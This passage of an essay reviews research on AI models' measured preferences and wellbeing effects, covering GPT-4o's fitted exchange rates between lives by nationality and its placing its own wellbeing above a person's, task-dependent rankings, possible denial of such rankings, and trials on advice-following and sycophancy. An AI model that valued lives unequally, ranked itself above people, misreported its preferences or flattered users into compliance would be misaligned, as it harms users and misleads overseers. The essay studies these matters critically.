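Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japan and the US, and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. Saving one Japanese person then has the same utility as saving ten Americans, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

Mazeika and colleagues found roughly that rate for GPT-4o. The model's choices also placed American lives well below Chinese lives in value, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. In a separate comparison using QALYs, its choices placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny ranking people by nationality when asked directly.

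The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of GPT-4o's choices in pairs that the researchers had set aside. If the model had answered at random, the figure would have been about 50%. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reported a similar average, 94%, for seven newer models.

This is good evidence that models have fairly consistent rankings, but much weaker evidence for a rate of ten to one. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is:

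exchange rate = exp((*b* for Japan − *b* for the US) / *a*)

If *a* is 0.5 instead of 1, the same gap of 2.3 implies 100 American lives for one Japanese life. A small *a* means that the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choices. Even a slight preference between countries will then look like an extreme exchange rate, although the model may simply be bad at taking numbers into account. That would still be a serious fault in an agent that allocates medicine, but it is different from valuing American lives far less than Japanese ones.

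The question is also ambiguous because it asks which state of the world the model prefers, without saying that the people in the other option will die. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model may assume its own starting point. A model might treat a rescue as better news in a country where it expects fewer rescues, but that preference wouldn't mean it would let ten Americans die to save one person in Japan.

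### The same model in a different task

A model usually faces such choices while writing or planning something. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, therefore put the same kinds of choices inside different tasks. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task.

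The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. Saving a life ranked above receiving money, which ranked above being in debt. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and rankings of similar outcomes, such as saving lives in different regions, were among the least stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate in one task was 2.47 times the rate in another. Claude's rates varied more, by a factor of 3.68.

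One particularly strange result is that when Claude was writing a school essay, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. This happened for two regions when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

The factor of 2.47 probably overstates the instability somewhat, because it compares the highest and lowest of five estimates, which would differ a little by chance even if the task had no effect. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated their rates differently from Mazeika and colleagues. They divided one utility by another, which requires a zero point, and they set zero at "no change". If the utility they divided by is close to zero, a tiny shift in it can make the ratio enormous, as can also happen with lives close to the neutral point.

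The effect of the task itself looks real, though. In a related test, where models ranked countries on things like beauty and life expectancy, changing the task significantly altered 37% of one model's comparisons, while rewording the question altered only 10%.

Models also may not act on their rankings of outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the utilities that models express and their behaviour. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests models' numerical judgments and concludes that they don't fit one stable set of dollar values. This is a problem for systems that use models to convert people's descriptions of what they want into numbers. Such a system could give a person a different decision because of how it questioned the model, even if the person hadn't changed their mind.

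Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's values. They simulated an assembly of citizens, using profiles from US census data, and trained a small Llama model to choose as the assembly did. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%. But language models played the citizens, so the citizens' views may well be less varied than those of real Americans, just as simulated satisfaction scores are less varied than real ones. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept. A real assembly would be much better, and probably not very expensive compared with training a large model.

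### Checking the rates against survey data

One could try to check these exchange rates against life satisfaction data. The table gives the value of an extra year of life for an average person in each of four countries, relative to an extra year for an average American. It uses national averages on the Cantril ladder and the lowest and highest neutral points in the range that the surveys best support.

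| Country | Average score | Relative value, neutral point 0.5 | Relative value, neutral point 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 6.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Japan | 6.1 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| India | 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Afghanistan | 1.45 | 0.15 | −0.24 |

The survey data don't support GPT-4o's rate. A year in Japan comes out slightly less valuable than a year in the US, and no neutral point below 6.1 would reverse that. Differences in remaining life expectancy couldn't produce a factor of ten either. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off could explain a preference for saving Pakistanis over Americans, but not a large gap between two rich countries whose averages differ by 0.7 points.

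But the survey's own rates are no better as a guide, because under them, an extra year for an Indian is worth roughly half to two-thirds as much as one for an American. If an official corrected GPT-4o's choices to match these rates, the choices would still discriminate, but in a different way.

If someone defended a model's rate by claiming that people in one country have much better lives, life satisfaction scores could still show that they don't. For most purposes, a simpler check is to require that a year of life counts the same everywhere. A health agency could give the model cases that differ only in the patient's nationality, embed them in the kind of report the model will actually write, and see whether its recommendations change.

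### Advice that people follow

Models affect wellbeing most directly by talking to people. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression, satisfaction and related matters into one wellbeing score. They measured it before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later.

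About 76% of the people who had discussed a problem later said they had followed the model's advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% did. In the hobby group, 60% said they had followed whatever advice came up.

The advice had no measurable benefit compared with talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower wellbeing than the hobby group. This may only mean that thinking about a problem is less pleasant than thinking about a hobby. Two to three weeks later, the groups showed no clear difference. Both groups also gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better.

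A company would draw different conclusions from this trial depending on its target. If it wanted users to follow the model's advice, it would steer them towards their personal problems. If it wanted them to feel good at the end of a session, it would steer them towards hobbies. If it wanted them to be better off a few weeks later, the trial would give it no reason to prefer either topic.

People who followed the advice reported larger gains in wellbeing than those who didn't, but this was also true in the hobby group, where the difference was, if anything, larger. People who are ready to change something in their lives are probably more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is.

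Giving the model personal information about the user raised the share who followed the advice from 74% to 78%. Wellbeing at the follow-up was slightly higher than with impersonal advice, but no higher than in the hobby group. All participants talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether talking to one is better than doing something else for 20 minutes. One conversation may also be too little to change anyone's life much.

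### Longer use and flattery

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer Google DeepMind trial, in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a questionnaire about the user, and a third had no personal information. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. But everyone used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show how those feelings would have changed without one.

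The trial mainly measured people's attitudes to the chatbot, what they told it and how much they relied on it. Akbulut and colleagues also describe earlier trials that looked at users' lives outside the conversation. In one, by Kirk and colleagues, a chatbot that remembered previous chats came to seem more like a friend, but users' social and emotional health was no better. In another, by Ibrahim and colleagues, repeatedly receiving sycophantic advice, which tells people what they want to hear, left users less satisfied with their interactions with other people.

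These results are a better example of approval diverging from wellbeing than the UK trial is. A chatbot can become more pleasant to use without benefiting its users, or while making their friends seem disappointing by comparison. The UK trial offers weak evidence of how this could happen. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice when the model had flattered them, so a company that trained its model to get people to follow advice could end up training it to flatter.

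Stanford researchers found that they could modify models to be less sycophantic, and that even making a model begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical (Stanford, 2026). Users may give lower ratings to a model that contradicts them, so a developer would need evidence other than ratings that the change was good for users.

Life satisfaction surveys could supply some of that evidence. A developer could randomly give users an old or a new version of a model and ask how satisfied they are with their lives three months later. If answers have a standard deviation of 2, detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes about 6,300 people in each group, which a large company could easily recruit. An effect that small would still matter, because if a hundred million people gained 0.1 points for a year, the total would be 10 million WELLBYs.

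A chatbot that often encourages gratitude might raise users' reported life satisfaction without improving their lives, so the developer would need to look at things like sleep, time spent with friends and use of mental health services as well. The developer would also have to keep the survey answers out of the model's training.

### Flourishing as an aim

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose building AI systems that actively support human flourishing as well as remaining safe. They argue that a model can satisfy a long list of safety rules and still be sycophantic or distracting. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, but the proposal does not represent any company's policy.

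Laukkonen and colleagues describe life satisfaction as only one part of flourishing, which also includes physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships. They expect the right mix to vary between people and cultures, and warn against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximize. They want users to choose their own goals, so that one person can ask for help with long-term plans and another can have a system that just follows instructions.

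This deals well with one problem from the cross-cultural research. A woman in Osaka who wants to be at 7 out of 10 could tell her assistant so, and it would have no reason to push her towards 10. This also makes life satisfaction more useful as a check. If she asked for help with her career and her satisfaction then fell from 7 to 5, the assistant could raise the drop with her and let her decide what to do.

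The proposal is less convincing as an alternative to having a target. Laukkonen and colleagues also call flourishing a "technical target", and a developer who trains a model towards it has to reward some answers more than others. If one answer is better for a user's health and another for their relationships, the training has to favour one of them, even if nobody writes down the weights. Letting users choose can settle this when the choice affects only them, but not when a hospital's agent has to divide its budget, because each patient could reasonably choose a rule that puts their own treatment first.
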